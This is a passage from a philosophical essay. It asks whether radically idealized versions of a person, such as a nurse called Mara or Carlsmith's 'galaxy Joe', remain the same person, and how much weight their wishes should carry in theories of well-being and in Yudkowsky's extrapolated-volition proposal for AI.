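The case for the gradual route is stronger with people. The Mara who took it really considered the arguments she remembers and could have objected or stopped at each step, while the Mara who changed overnight only seems to remember considering them. A gradual history is therefore good evidence that the actual Mara would accept the final views if someone led her through the reasons for them. But an accurate prediction of the gradual route would provide the same evidence, even if nobody ever took it. The gradual Mara's advice is more trustworthy because of this connection to Mara's own reasoning, and it is not obvious that identity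 adds anything.

It is also unclear how slowly a gradual change has to happen. Parfit asks for enough links "over every day". If Mara took all forty-four steps in one day, fewer than 1% of her links would last from that day to the next. Read literally, Parfit's definition would then imply that the chain had broken, even though no single step was large.

### A day that holds 2,700 years

This problem arises for any proposal that includes faster thought, as Yudkowsky's does. A mind running at a million times normal speed would get through Mara's thousand years in under nine hours. If the forty-four steps were evenly spaced, Mara would lose a tenth of her remaining links about every twenty-three years of her own experience. She would experience this as a slow change, but her family would find that almost everything about her had changed since the day before.

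Gilmore, in *The Metaphysics of Mortals*, discusses Lewis's distinction between external time, which is time itself, and personal time, which is roughly what a traveller's own wristwatch measures. Gilmore reports Roy Sorensen's argument that personal time is what matters to the value of a life. Sorensen thinks that fitting infinitely many years of personal time into the next hour would be almost as good as ordinary immortality, and that having only one hour of personal time, spread over infinitely many years of external time, would be as bad as dying soon. If Sorensen is right, it would be odd to use external time to decide whether Mara has survived.

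Personal time is not quite the right measure either. Following Lewis, Gilmore measures it by how much a person changes compared with a typical human being, counting digestion and hair growth as well as the gain and loss of memories. These changes keep pace with one another in a time traveller, but they would not in a fast-thinking Mara, whose hair would grow for nine hours while her mind aged a thousand years. Even the time she experiences is only a rough guide to how many psychological links she loses, because a convert may lose more links in an afternoon than a nun does in ten years of repeating the same prayers.

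Connectedness depends on the number of changes. Parfit makes a related point about people who care less about their distant future. Some care less simply because it is distant, but others care less because less of what they are now, such as their present hopes and loves, will survive until then.

A test of continuity that limits how much a person can change in each stage also needs a minimum length for stages. If stages could be as short as we liked, almost no change would break continuity. A stroke might destroy someone's memories and character in one second, but they would lose very little in each thousandth of that second. It seems reasonable to require that each stage last long enough for the person to remember things, form intentions and think about the next change. A day as the person experiences it would be about right. Because this standard uses experienced time, fast thought does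 not in itself break continuity, and a gradual improvement remains gradual however little calendar time it takes.

### The same organism

Eric Olson and David DeGrazia defend the biological view, which holds that a person is a human organism and persists as long as its biological life continues. On this view, beliefs and memories have no bearing on whether a person persists, so Mara survives any improvement, gradual or abrupt, that leaves her organism alive. Even an exact computer simulation of Mara would not be her, because it would not be that organism.

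The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the main challenge to the biological view is a case in which surgeons move someone's cerebrum, the part of the brain that supports thought and memory, into another body and keep the original body alive. Most people feel that the person goes with the cerebrum, but on the biological view the person is the body left behind. Defenders can reply that what makes someone the same individual need not be what matters practically or morally.

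Another suggested reply, from Moore and Gottlieb's *Never forget where you came from*, is that identity may be a biological reality that holds up well in any life we are likely to lead, and that a theory that covers such lives may be good enough. This is a fair answer to an objection about brain transplants, but it is less useful here because the most idealized selves are not realistic.

Speeding up Mara's thinking raises a particular difficulty. Nerve cells fire at most several hundred times a second, so a biological brain could not think a million times faster than it does now. A Mara who did a thousand years of thinking in less than a day would almost certainly be running on a machine, and on the biological view she would not be Mara. This need not be a problem for Yudkowsky, because his AI only has to predict Mara's wishes.

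The biological view also makes it very easy to remain the same person. A patient in a permanent vegetative state is still the same organism, but has no wishes to consult. If the thousand-year Mara has special standing, it can't be merely because she has the same living body as the nurse.

### Which Maras are Mara

The table applies these criteria to Mara's idealized versions, assuming that each develops from the actual Mara. The machine in the fifth row takes over from her brain and has its own mind. For continuity, a day means a day as Mara experiences it.

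| Idealized Mara | Continuity with any reliable cause | Continuity with its normal cause | Lewis's theory | Biological view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows which treatment works | Mara | Mara | Mara | Mara |
| Has read for ten more years | Mara | Mara | Mara | Mara |
| Has thought for a thousand years, in her own living body | Mara | Mara | Someone else | Mara |
| Has the same final mind, but acquired it overnight in her own body | Someone else | Someone else | Someone else | Mara |
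| Has thought for a thousand years on a machine | Mara | Someone else | Someone else | Someone else |
| Thinks in concepts no human being can hold, reached by small steps in her own body | Mara | Doubtful | Someone else, if few links remain | Mara, if she is still the same organism |

All the criteria give the same result for the two modest versions. They give different results for the Mara who has thought for a thousand years, depending mostly on how she came to exist. If she developed gradually and in her own body, only Lewis's theory, which faces serious objections, makes her someone else. So the premise that a far-idealized self is not the same person is probably false of her, at least as a claim about numerical identity. The premise is much more plausible for a self that appears overnight or exists only on a machine.

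Even so, the nurse may find it little comfort that the thousand-year Mara would be her. Parfit imagines immortal people whose direct links last for only about five hundred years. When one of them says "I spent a period exploring the Himalayas", listeners can't assume that the speaker remembers the mountains or still has the character of the person who went there. He suggests that they might call a self that remote an "ancestral self" and keep "past self" for the selves to which they still have direct links. The thousand-year Mara could truthfully say that she was once a nurse who prayed, but the nurse would be little more than an ancestral self to her.

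Parfit thinks most of us would regret losing all our memories, ceasing to love the people we love, or losing the parts of our character that we value, even if continuity never broke. Yet people also give up some links on purpose, and Mara began her studies because she wanted to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions deliberate self-development as a reason to think that continuity matters as well as connectedness. Whether Mara should mind her losses depends on which links she lost, because a simple count would give her faith the same weight as the memory of a bus ride.

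## Minds far more intelligent than the person they came from

The most extreme idealized version of Mara thinks in concepts that no human being can hold. She need not have lost anything, since she could remember Mara's first forty years better than Mara does, pray as often and love the same people. If she is still a different person, it must be because her mind has grown so much.

Parfit's definition of continuity does not support this idea, because it counts only the links that survive between two stages of a life, not what else the later stage contains. A mind that keeps all of Mara's memories, beliefs and intentions is strongly connected to her even if it has a billion others. If we instead measured the surviving links as a share of the later mind, that share would soon be tiny. But an adult also has far more in her mind than she had at five, and nobody thinks that learning to read ended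 the five-year-old's existence. Growth seems to threaten identity only if it causes losses.

### Galaxy Joe

Some philosophers define a person's good by what that person would want with full information. They often write as if an ordinary human could have full information after a few modest changes. Joe Carlsmith thinks a fully informed being would be more like a god, and imagines "galaxy Joe", a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy.

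Galaxy Joe shows the original Joe his ideal world, where complex patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines that compute something Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and mentions abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe replies that the closest short answer is no. Joe can create either this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He sees the appeal of the puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him choosing them would be a terrible mistake.

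Joe knows he would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same enhancement. He still has to decide whether the enhancement would show him something precious or turn him into a being whose wishes matter no more to him than an alien's. Carlsmith mentions the worry that galaxy Joe might not be Joe, but doubts that it matters, because a defender of idealized selves could rely on psychological continuity instead of identity. Settling the question of identity would not help Joe much anyway, because even if he were certain that galaxy Joe was himself, he would still have no idea why the light is better than the puppies.

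It would help Joe to know that only his intelligence had grown and that his values had stayed the same. Carlsmith explains why this is hard to establish for a human by comparing people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in one place in its program. Engineers could make Clippy far more intelligent and then check that the goal was still there. A person's values are a tangle of beliefs, habits and feelings, with no single place to check. On the theories Carlsmith is discussing, a person's idealized attitudes also determine what is valuable for them, so there is no separate record to check those attitudes against. The idea of making Joe more intelligent while keeping his values the same may therefore have no definite meaning.

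Rosati's criticism of ideal advisers suggests that some gains in understanding are bound to change what a person cares about. As Norlin (1995) explains, an adviser who fully grasps someone's options may need emotional capacities that the person lacks. For example, someone may freely point out her friends' faults. To understand how uncomfortable this makes them, her adviser must empathize with them, and will then probably want her to stop. But if she has no empathy, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants.

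Rosati goes further and doubts that a fully informed adviser is possible. It takes one sort of person to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others and a different sort to fully appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could appreciate both might have no settled character on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that she has not proved a fully informed adviser impossible, and that her arguments don't apply to a more modest adviser, who knows only what the person is capable of knowing. Mara with ten more years of reading could be such an adviser, but galaxy Joe could not.

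### A fully informed dog

Carlsmith also asks what an ant would value if it had full information. In another example, an owner is deciding whether to have a dog called Fido put down, and Carlsmith asks whether the owner should consult the vastly more intelligent being that Fido might have become. It seems strange to give such a being much authority over Fido. Carlsmith does not present this as a precise objection, but anyone who would give a human's idealized self more authority needs to say what makes humans different.

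Fido is dying, and his owner needs to know how much pain Fido is in and whether he still enjoys his food and walks. A vet can find this out. A Fido with the mind of a god would know it too, but he might also have come to love mathematics, which has no bearing on what to do for the dying dog.

Unlike Fido, adult humans wonder whether they want the right things. Mara sometimes regrets her old wishes, tries to become more patient and asks herself what she would think if she knew more. An idealized Mara continues an inquiry that the actual Mara began. People can also follow reasons, so a better-informed self can often explain its advice to them.

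Yudkowsky worries that an AI that extrapolated only an infant's own wishes might not lead the infant towards adulthood, even though the infant is human. The idea that infants should become adults comes from their genes and their parents, and a six-month-old has no such idea. Yudkowsky would therefore let the wishes of humanity as a whole decide what happens to infants.

On some matters, though, Mara's position is much like Fido's. She wants to know which treatment will work, and perhaps whether her faith is true, but she has never asked a question to which a world of flickering mirrors could be the answer.

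### Whether great intelligence would cost Mara her past

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that radical enhancement puts a person's identity at risk by weakening their memory of their own life. An article on the website of IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, sets out his argument roughly as follows:

1. Memories of one's own life are integral to one's identity.
2. Remembering depends on other mental resources. The brain stores outlines of events, not recordings, and fills them in with the help of present knowledge, skills and interests.
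3. Radical enhancement would change these resources so much that the enhanced person might be unable, or unwilling, to reconstruct the memories.
4. Radical enhancement therefore threatens identity.

Agar intends the argument to work for numerical identity and also for whatever makes it worthwhile to go on living. He claims only that there is a risk, and that people would be wise to avoid it.

Agar illustrates how memory can fail with reports that Ronald Reagan, who had Alzheimer's disease, forgot in his last years that he had been president. Agar suspects that the outlines of the memories survived but that Reagan had lost the background knowledge he needed to fill them in. His example of enhancement is Anaplian, a character in Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter* who comes from a society with sixteenth-century technology. She gains great strength, the ability to sense radio waves and the power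 to switch off pain, and then cares less and less about who she used to be. The IEET article notes that she has other reasons for this, because her people were backward and patriarchal, but Agar expects radical enhancement to have a similar effect on people from better societies. In the article's everyday example, a bicycle ride of 120 kilometres is an achievement now, but a radically enhanced rider might think it too trivial to remember.

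The comparison with Reagan is weak because Alzheimer's disease destroys background knowledge, while enhancement adds to it. A Mara with a vastly larger mind still knows what a hospital is and how a nurse feels at the end of a night shift, and she has room to remember every shift. She may have no interest in recalling them, but memories she could recall still link her to her past, and people don't become someone else when they stop caring about their school prizes. The third premise is most plausible when it is about willingness. In that case, the threat comes from a change in what Mara cares about, and greater intelligence matters only because it may cause that change.

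The IEET article compares Agar's worry to the decision to start smoking. Someone who values their health has reason to treat their future smoking self as an opponent, because that self will be addicted and will want to continue. Similarly, Mara can't count on a radically enhanced self to protect what she loves now. She therefore has good reason to hesitate before becoming that self, and perhaps to distrust its advice. But this doesn't show that the enhanced self is someone else, since the future smoker is certainly the same person who lit the first cigarette.

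DeGrazia (2005), in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, answers an earlier claim of this kind by distinguishing numerical identity from narrative identity, which is close to practical identity but also includes the story a person would tell of their life. An adolescent in an identity crisis is unsure of their narrative identity. DeGrazia thinks some objections to enhancement confuse the two when they argue that enhancement is highly problematic because it alters identity. Enhancement alters only narrative identity, but the assumption that altering identity is highly problematic is safe only for numerical identity. Anaplian's indifference to her past likewise shows that her narrative identity has changed, not that she has ceased to exist.

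DeGrazia argues that enhancement leaves numerical identity intact because the enhanced person will remember life before it and will keep most of their intentions and attitudes. On psychological theories, one mental life has to continue, but its abilities can change. He also denies that intelligence is so central to a person that nobody should alter it. Parents already try to make their children more intelligent with preschool and educational games, and retired people do crosswords to keep their minds active.

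DeGrazia's examples are modest, such as an academic called Darian who wants a better memory and to need a couple of hours' less sleep. These changes are far smaller than galaxy Joe's, and Agar could reply that radical enhancement is the point at which people would stop remembering their lives before it. But if greater knowledge and a larger memory make it easier to remember, as seems likely, DeGrazia's answer covers the radical cases too. In that case, growth in intelligence does not by itself make the idealized self a numerically different person.

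### Merging with a machine

The method of enhancement may matter more than the amount. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, imagine a shop in 2045 that sells "Merge", a bundle of enhancements that gradually augments all of a customer's mental functions and moves them to the cloud over five years. Whether the customer survives depends on what a person is:

- If people are essentially their brains, Merge kills the customer.
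- If people are souls, the customer survives only if the soul stays with the enhanced mind.
- If survival depends on psychological continuity, radical changes to memory or personality could break it.
- If there is no self, there is nobody whose survival is at stake.

An experiment could not easily decide between these theories, because whichever was true, the being in the cloud would remember the customer's life and believe itself to be the customer. Turner and Schneider therefore recommend "metaphysical humility". They want sellers to tell buyers about the dispute, as patients are told about the risks of a drug. They also advise people to use AI to supplement healthy brain tissue rather than replace it, though they add that a person might still not survive a radical enough supplement.

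This is sensible advice for anyone thinking of buying Merge, because a mistake could be fatal. Mara does not take that risk if she only asks what a merged Mara would want for her. However, if special standing depended on numerical identity, she would not know how much weight to give the answer until philosophers agreed on what a person is. Their disagreement would be an odd reason for her to ignore good medical advice.

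### Fred and the distance of a wish

Yudkowsky thought that extrapolating a person far enough might produce a mind too powerful and alien for the actual person to understand. He tried to say how much such a mind's wishes should count.

The Fred who knows that the diamond is in box B is so close to the actual Fred that we say "Fred wants box B" without mentioning an idealized self. The hunter-gatherer Fred is much further from a Fred who could write the code for a safe AI. He would have to learn several sciences, acquire new skills, answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and perhaps become smarter. Different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs.

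Even so, some of Fred's present wishes already apply to things he has no concept of. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips. An idealized Fred who rejects the paperclip AI is protecting Fred's family and home, so it is easy to see why his wish should count for the actual Fred. Galaxy Joe may also be protecting something Joe loves, but he can't show Joe what it is.

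Yudkowsky's measure of distance reflects how firm the steps of an extrapolation were, as well as how hard the resulting wish would be to explain. He distinguishes three distances from the person's actual decision, which he calls "ground zero":

- *Short distance.* The person would readily agree if someone explained the wish.
- *Medium distance.* The person would need long education and argument, after which the wish would seem obvious.
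- *Long distance.* The person finds the wish incomprehensible. It doesn't shock or annoy them, because they can make nothing of it.

Fred's wish for box B is at short distance, his rejection of his plan to murder Steve once his hatred has faded is at medium distance, and galaxy Joe's wish for the mirrors is at long distance. Yudkowsky suspects we would call the distance in the murder case short if people routinely altered their own minds.

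When one person helps another, the helper should normally act on an idealized version of the other person's wishes only if it is close to what they actually want. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should leave it there. People are bad at predicting one another's deeper wishes and too ready to interfere for someone's own good.

### Why a warning should carry further than an instruction

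Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should give less weight to the wishes of our future selves the more distant they are from us, and that this weight should fall much faster for "do this" than for "do not do that". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves place a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. That is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it may not be a good reason to encourage people today to fill their lives with cheesecake.

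The proposal depends on how many possible futures a piece of advice rules out. A warning usually rules out a few, while a positive instruction rules out all but a few, so following a mistaken warning tends to do less harm. On this rule, Joe should not fill the world with mirrors just because galaxy Joe says so, but if some of the machines already exist, he probably should not smash them.

Galaxy Joe could say "Do not use the world for anything except mirrors", which sounds like a warning but leaves almost no options open, so the wording of the advice can't be what matters. Following a real warning can also do harm. If an incomprehensible Mara warned the nurse against both of her treatments and the nurse obeyed, she might die of an illness that one of them would have cured. The rule works best when doing nothing is fairly safe.

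Yudkowsky called distance and its companion measures "ad hoc" and expected to replace them with something more elegant. Later in the same paper, he still thought that the rules about how much influence a wish should have might suit a world run by such an AI. But he no longer wanted to rely on them in its initial design, because they could make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. He would let people's medium-distance wishes determine whether their long-distance ones were followed. He could imagine handing the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but wrote, "I would want there to be a comprehensible reason".

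Yudkowsky has since become more cautious about the proposal. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page, describes it as far too difficult a goal for the first very advanced AI and recommends limited tasks instead. In a note added in 2023, he wrote that "baseline humans", meaning people with present-day minds, probably should not try to implement it, even after long deliberation. The note concerns a flaw in one method of combining different people's wishes, so it does not settle how to treat a single person's distant self.

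### Advice that the actual person could accept

Shemmer proposes a limit on Railton's account that would exclude many incomprehensible wishes. To protect the actual person's autonomy, the idealized self should give only advice that the actual person could, at least in principle, reasonably accept. They don't have to understand the justification themselves, as long as there could be someone they have good reason to trust who could understand it. Mara may know little pharmacology, for example, but her doctor can check the case for the second treatment.

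Shemmer tests the limit on several cases:

- *The petrol.* The man who takes petrol for gin wants to live, and other people can confirm what is in his glass, so his idealized self can justify telling him not to drink it.
- *The ice cream.* Someone has eaten only chocolate ice cream, and their idealized self has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer thinks that the idealized self can't justify recommending vanilla, because the new preference does not follow from anything that the actual person already wants.
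- *The film.* A man wants to see a good action film and chooses the latest Bond. His idealized self knows that he will hate it and would have loved a drama. But the Bond film is a good action film, so no information would justify changing his mind.
- *The convert.* A man who hates gay people has an idealized self who spent two weeks on an island with a gay man and lost his prejudice. The idealized self thinks that the actual man would be happier without his hatred. The actual man can only conclude that his adviser has gone mad.

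Most people would say that the drama and the loss of the hatred would make these lives better. Shemmer admits this and leaves open whether we should reject the account of well-being or revise our intuitions.

The limit is more attractive as a rule for helpers than as part of a definition of well-being. A friend could tell the film-goer that people with his tastes nearly always dislike the Bond film, and the film-goer would have reason to listen, because he wants to enjoy his evening. Shemmer doesn't allow this reply, because a theory that explains pleasure and well-being through desire can't assume a desire for pleasure. Someone who is just trying to help a friend can assume it. The convert is still a difficult case, because the actual man trusts nobody who could explain what he is missing.

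Galaxy Joe's recommendation fails the test if nobody Joe could reasonably trust understands it. But Joe might trust a slightly more intelligent Joe, who trusts a slightly more intelligent one, and so on up to galaxy Joe. If trust can pass along this chain, even a recommendation that Joe can't understand might be acceptable.

### The ladder of intelligible steps

This suggests a different limit, which requires each version of a person to be able to explain itself to the version just before it. Education works similarly. A six-year-old can't understand why an eighteen-year-old student finds quantum mechanics beautiful, but each year's lessons make sense to someone who has finished the previous year's.

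The limit also rules out changes that bypass a person's understanding, such as an overnight rearrangement of the brain. LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's theory, similarly counts only arguments that are not "hacking my brain". Its example of such hacking is rotating spiral patterns that could change a viewer's mind without providing any reason.

Small steps can still add up to a complete transformation, as they can with memories and beliefs. It is no objection that Mara could not understand the version at the top, because the point of the ladder is to reach wishes that she can't yet understand. The trouble is that it has no fixed direction. People can understand a change without thinking it an improvement, and many different next steps are intelligible from any point. Suppose that Mara changes in this way:

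1. She decides to ration her sympathy at work, because nurses who feel everything burn out.
2. She finds that she makes better decisions, and begins to regard sympathy as a distraction from results.
3. She can't follow up every patient, so she judges results by the hospital's statistics.
4. She comes to care about good statistics for their own sake, as people who count their steps for their health can end up caring about the count.
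5. She grows to love the order in the figures and prefers patterns more regular than any hospital can produce.
6. She wants to fill the world with machines that make such patterns, whether or not it contains any patients.

Each Mara can understand the next, but the nurse at the start would be horrified by the one at the end. The same nurse could also have responded to her exhaustion by praying more, and reached a life of complete self-sacrifice through steps just as easy to understand. Since the limit allows both routes, staying within it does little to show that the final wishes deserve any authority over the nurse.

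Requiring each version to approve of the next step, as well as understand it, does not solve the problem. Each Mara on the way to the machines could approve, since each has a reason that seems good to her at the time. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She knows she would approve afterwards, but she can still reasonably wonder whether the book would enlighten or corrupt her. Approval afterwards is weak evidence that a change was good, because successful brainwashing also produces approval.

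Under the theory described on LessWrong, changing a person does not change what is right for them. If a pill made Mara want to kill people, killing would not become right. The actual person's standards still determine what is right, but the pill is an easy case. The novel and the ladder are harder because they change a person through reading and reflection, which the actual person normally trusts.

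More checking at each step would not help much either. Carlsmith considers ten copies of a person who think for a thousand years and never take a step that ten other copies would reject after thinking about it for a thousand years. This might catch many mistakes, but there is no obvious reason to stop at ten copies, and checkers who have changed along with the thinkers may have drifted in the same way.

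The actual Mara could be a better checker in some cases. She does not need to follow every step to reject a version of herself who no longer cares whether patients live. But nobody can give Joe a similar description of what galaxy Joe wants, so he would need some other reason for trust, such as a long record of good advice, which is why patients trust their doctors' judgement. However, Joe can judge the record only where he understands the results and cares about them, and it is little evidence about an adviser who recommends caring about something entirely new. Something has to stay the same from the bottom of the ladder to the top, and for Mara an obvious candidate is her concern for her patients.

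## Values and character that make someone who they are

In *The Constitution of Selves* (first published in 1996), Schechtman (2018) distinguishes two questions about identity. The reidentification question is whether a person at one time is the same individual as a person at another. The characterization question is which beliefs, values and desires are truly a person's own. An amnesiac who asks "Who am I?" is raising the first question, because she wants to know her name and history, while a confused adolescent who already knows both is raising the second.

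Origin, continuity of memory and having the same living body are all relevant to reidentification, which is the question of whether someone is the same person as before. The Mara who has thought for a thousand years in her own body passes most of these tests. But she has lost the nurse's faith, so a description of what is truly the nurse's own would not fit her.

Philosophers have usually tied four practical matters to reidentification: survival, moral responsibility, concern for one's own future, and compensation. For example, it seems fair to blame someone for a theft only if that very person committed it. Metapsychology's review of *The Constitution of Selves* explains that Schechtman ties all four to characterization instead. If she is right, special standing may belong with them, because letting an idealized self settle one's good is a lot like caring about one's own future. This would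 also explain why the cruel Mara had as good a claim as the wise one under the tests of numerical identity. Characterization isn't enough on its own, though, because we have to know which person Mara is before we can ask which values are hers.

Schechtman's own answer to the characterization question was that people make themselves who they are by organizing their experience as an implicit story. In niin & näin's *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, an interviewer asks her about a later view, on which identity is more like a piece of music unfolding over time and may not require skill at storytelling. Both views allow for conversion. Augustine's life makes a good story partly because he gave up his old way of living. Mara's loss of faith might fit her story just as well, so we still need to know which of her values an idealization has to keep.

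### Projects that give a reason to live

Bernard Williams thought that some desires matter more than others because they give people a reason to be alive. Gorman explains his distinction between conditional and categorical desires in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*. A conditional desire presupposes that one will be living. Someone may want to go on wearing youthful clothes in their nineties, but this gives them no reason to reach ninety. A categorical desire does not depend on this assumption. If a person considers suicide and decides to live, a desire of this kind, such as the desire to bring up a child, must have settled the matter. Williams thought that most people have a "nexus of projects", and that life would lose its meaning only if all or most of them were lost.

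He called projects of this kind ground projects. Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, notes that they can conflict radically with morality but need not be selfish. Mara's care for her patients could be a ground project, and so could devotion to one other person. According to Thomas, in *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, ground projects make up a person's practical identity.

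The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes how he thought a moral theory could threaten a person's values and character. George, a chemist, could take a job making weapons of mass destruction, which he opposes. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on everyone, would tell him to take it, because his family needs the money and the next candidate would do more harm. Williams objected that utilitarianism attacks George's integrity, in the old sense of wholeness, by requiring him to set aside what his life is about whenever doing so would have a better total effect. Mara could make a similar complaint if a being who cared about none of her projects could overrule them, and it would be little comfort to her that the being was numerically herself.

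Williams separated these two points when he asked whether anyone should want to live for ever. His example was Elina Makropulos, an opera character who has lived an extra three hundred years by taking an elixir and is too bored to take another dose. He argued that endless life would be desirable only if the same person lived it and it was suitably related to that person's present aims. Altshuler (2015) defends the second condition in *Immortality, Identity, and Desirability*, arguing that after enough changes of character, a future self would be further from one's present aims than the next-door neighbour is, even if it was the same person in some broad sense. The thousand-year Mara could likewise meet the first condition and fail the second.

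### Noggle's web

Noggle built a similar condition into a theory of well-being. He says a hypothetical change preserves someone's integrity if and only if it preserves the concerns, attitudes and other mental states that make up their self. He identifies these by picturing a mind as a web.

The beliefs near the centre of a person's web of beliefs support many others. They include simple truths of logic and arithmetic, as well as the religious, political or scientific convictions through which the person interprets what they learn. Noggle thinks that losing such a conviction might change someone's thinking almost as much as ceasing to believe that 2 + 2 = 4.

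Desires form a web too. At the centre are a few very general desires, such as those for food, love, self-esteem and achievement, which are probably innate, along with each person's own projects and values. Beliefs about how to achieve these things produce more specific desires. Mara wants to help the sick and believes that the man in bed six needs a new dressing, so she wants to change his dressing. Whims, moods and beliefs about what one currently sees are at the edge. The centre affects them much more than they affect it, so they can change all day without changing who someone is.

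Noggle's rule is that idealization may correct the periphery but must leave the core largely alone. His main reason is that we correct a person's lesser desires only to bring them into line with what that person cares about most. He does not think ideal desires detect what is good for someone in the way that ideal beliefs might detect what is true, because truth is the same for everyone, while what makes one person well off may do nothing for another. The rule also helps with Velleman's doubt about whether there is any fact about what a greatly changed person would want, because an intact core leaves enough of the person to settle what they would want.

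Noggle might have become a monk or a neo-Nazi. Without the rule, his ideal observer would have to take up their points of view too, so their wishes would bear on what is good for him. Counting only actual desires doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose someone would like a minor political career, and would have one if they converted to extreme racism and rose through the Ku Klux Klan. A theory on which anything that would satisfy an actual desire is good for a person would have to approve of the conversion. The theory could count only conversions that are improvements, but then it would need the ideal observer again.

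### What the rule allows Mara

The Mara who knows which treatment will work differs from the actual nurse in one peripheral belief, so her preference counts. The preference of a Mara who has read for ten more years also counts, if she keeps her faith and her care for patients. She could keep both whether she read in a convent or in a teaching hospital, so the rule gives no way to choose between those two versions of her.

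The rule depends on which attitudes change, not on how they change. It excludes the thousand-year Mara because she has lost her faith, however gradually she lost it. But it would allow a machine to put a fact about the two treatments into the nurse's head overnight.

Some of what the thousand-year Mara has learned can still be useful to the nurse. We can ask what the nurse would want if she had the later Mara's knowledge but kept her own faith. This is easy to imagine when the knowledge is about drug doses, but harder when it is historical evidence about scripture, because someone who takes in that evidence may be unable to keep the beliefs it threatens.

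The idealized Mara who thinks in concepts no human can hold may have kept her prayers and her love of her patients. But Noggle counts the basic way a person organizes information as part of the core, and hers has changed completely. Excluding her seems too strict, because she still has everything the nurse valued. But if the rule required only that values and convictions be preserved, it would include her, and the nurse would again get advice that nobody could explain to her.

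Noggle also points out that people expect an ideal observer to share their values, because valuing something means thinking it really is valuable. If someone asked Mara, the nurse, what she would believe if she were perfectly informed, she would probably say that she would still believe in God. If an AI modeled her idealized self as an atheist, she might question the model before her faith.

### The follower of Ayn Rand

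In 1996 Rosati put a difficult case to Noggle. A man whom Noggle calls Randy is devoted to the ideas of novelist Ayn Rand. He has memorized her book *The Virtue of Selfishness* and organized his life around its principles. He has trouble keeping friends, and even his family find him rude and dogmatic. This puzzles him, and he would very much like to be less isolated. His devotion to Rand's ideas seems to be making his life worse, but the rule protects it because it is a core commitment.

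Noggle replies that Randy has two conflicting core values. Either could improve his life, but he can't have both, and good things need not be compatible. If the conflict becomes too great, Randy may have to consider giving one up. That choice would be partly about what is good for him and partly about who to be. He could still use the values he doesn't doubt to decide.

The rule can help Randy more than this reply suggests. He doesn't know why people avoid him, and that ignorance is not central to who he is. If he understood how he sounds at dinner, he might stop lecturing and still keep all his principles. The case is harder if his principles leave no room for friendship. Noggle suggests asking how Randy can coherently keep most of what he values. But Randy has spent years building his life around Rand, so many of his attitudes depend on her and few depend on friendship. A test of overall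 fit favours the commitment he has had longer to build on, and so could leave him lonely.

Noggle accepts that a self will almost certainly have more than one core. Velleman (2005) goes further in *Self to Self*, holding that "the self" does not refer to any single thing. If either is right, an instruction to leave the self intact may be ambiguous. Randy the disciple and Randy the lonely man would each recognize a different idealized self as his own.

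### A core conviction that is false

A false belief can be central to someone's life. Suppose Anton has spent thirty years growing a herb that he believes cures cancer. He gives it to patients, has lost a marriage over it and understands all of medicine through his belief in it, but the herb does nothing. Anton now has a cancer that surgery would cure, and he wants to treat it with the herb.

If the conviction is part of Anton's core, the rule forbids correcting it, and the herb would seem to be good for him. That is as odd as saying that petrol is good for a drinker who mistakes it for gin. It would mean that a mistake determines what is good for someone only if it is big enough.

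Noggle could reply that core desires are usually general. Anton may want above all to heal people and to stay alive, and the herb may be just a means to those ends. Correcting his belief about the herb would then serve his core desires. But over thirty years, a person can come to love a means for its own sake.

A better reply starts from Noggle's remark that to believe something is to believe that it is true. Anton is devoted to the herb because he thinks it works, so he may well want to know if it doesn't. In that case, he has reason to welcome the correction, even though it would break up much of his core. If he would sincerely rather die believing in the herb, his case becomes like Randy's, and his devotion to the herb conflicts with his wish to live.

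The same test could be applied by Mara to her faith.

If there is no God and a believer would want to know it, her idealized self could know it and still be true to who she is. But if her faith is a loyalty that she thinks no evidence should change, that self would have abandoned something she meant to keep.

### Bad convictions and two questions about a good life

The rule protects wicked convictions as well as mistaken ones. If hatred of gay people is part of the core of the man in Shemmer's example, no moderate idealization will remove it. Under Noggle's rule, neither Noggle's wishes nor the neo-Nazi's count towards the other person's good.

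Noggle accepts this result. He thinks that evil people can flourish by satisfying evil desires, and that this is part of what makes them evil. He adds that most of them may be conflicted, because their evil desires frustrate some decent core ones.

Noggle's main reply is that what is good for the self someone already has is a separate question from what kind of self to be. A chess player looking for a good move has no use for advice about draughts, but may still wonder whether to play draughts instead. Similarly, a person might have to choose between becoming a wealthy drug dealer and becoming an underpaid social worker. The dealer may have more well-being even though the social worker leads the better life. Noggle thinks people making such choices typically appeal to moral ideals or to ideals of an admirable life.

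This works as a defence of a theory of well-being, but it seems to undercut the special authority of idealized selves. If moral ideals favour social work, a wise stranger could point this out as well as anyone. When the thousand-year Mara says that the nurse would live better without her faith, she is talking about what kind of self to be. On Noggle's view, it is hard to see why having begun as Mara should give her any special authority about that.

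Noggle admits that there is no sharp line between core and periphery. The closer a change gets to the core, the more a question about someone's well-being becomes a question about who to be. The lack of a sharp line seems harmless, since an idealized self's special standing could also fade gradually.

A more serious difficulty is that Noggle describes the core in two ways. Sometimes an attitude is central because many others depend on it, and sometimes because the person is committed to it. Yudkowsky's Fred, who hopes to become someone who hates nobody, shows that an attitude can be central in the first sense but not the second. His hatred of Steve might shape his friendships, his work and most of his evenings, so that a great deal depends on it, even though he has no commitment to it.

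### Wanting to want something else

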